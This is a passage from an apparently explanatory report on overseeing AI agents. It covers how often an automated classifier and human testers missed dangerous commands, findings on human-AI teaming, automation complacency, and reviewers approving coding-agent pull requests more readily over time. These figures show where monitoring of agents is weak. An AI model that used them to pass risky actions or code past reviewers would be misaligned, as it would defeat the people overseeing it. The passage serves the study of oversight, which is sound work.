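The tester study is one of the few that allow a comparison of human review, auto mode and the two combined. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had rejected six of those. If either could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of the ones auto mode missed, which suggests that both found the same commands hard to judge. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better, but the study didn't test this.

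This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues, in both 2024 and 2026, that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis the average loss was 0.23 standard deviations, but the combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, as they do when approving a command.

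In many of those experiments, the person received the AI's advice and made the final decision, so they could replace a better judgement with a worse one. The same can happen when a user can overrule an automated block. If the person can only reject proposals that the automated check has allowed, no extra harm gets through, but more good proposals are lost.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, as software takes over routine checks, people get less practice and know less about what is going on when a difficult case reaches them. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses, but their paper doesn't test these measures.

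### Reviewing code that a machine wrote

Reviewing a repair to a model is more like reviewing a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code, than approving a single command. The reviewer can read the whole change and isn't holding up an agent in the middle of a task.

Even so, reviewers seem to become more lenient with coding agents over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their 11,429 reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

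The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because people commented less as they approved more. But people would also comment less and approve more if the agents' code had improved. The agents received updates that year, and the study did not measure the quality of their code.

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), by Tao, Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 95 people fixed software bugs. Some were told only where the bug was, and others received a machine-written patch of high or low quality. Good patches helped people fix more bugs correctly, especially difficult ones, but people given poor patches did worse than those told only the location. The tools that wrote the patches are long out of date, but with any debugger that proposes repairs, a person who has to approve a bad one may end up with a worse result than if the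 tool had only pointed to the fault.
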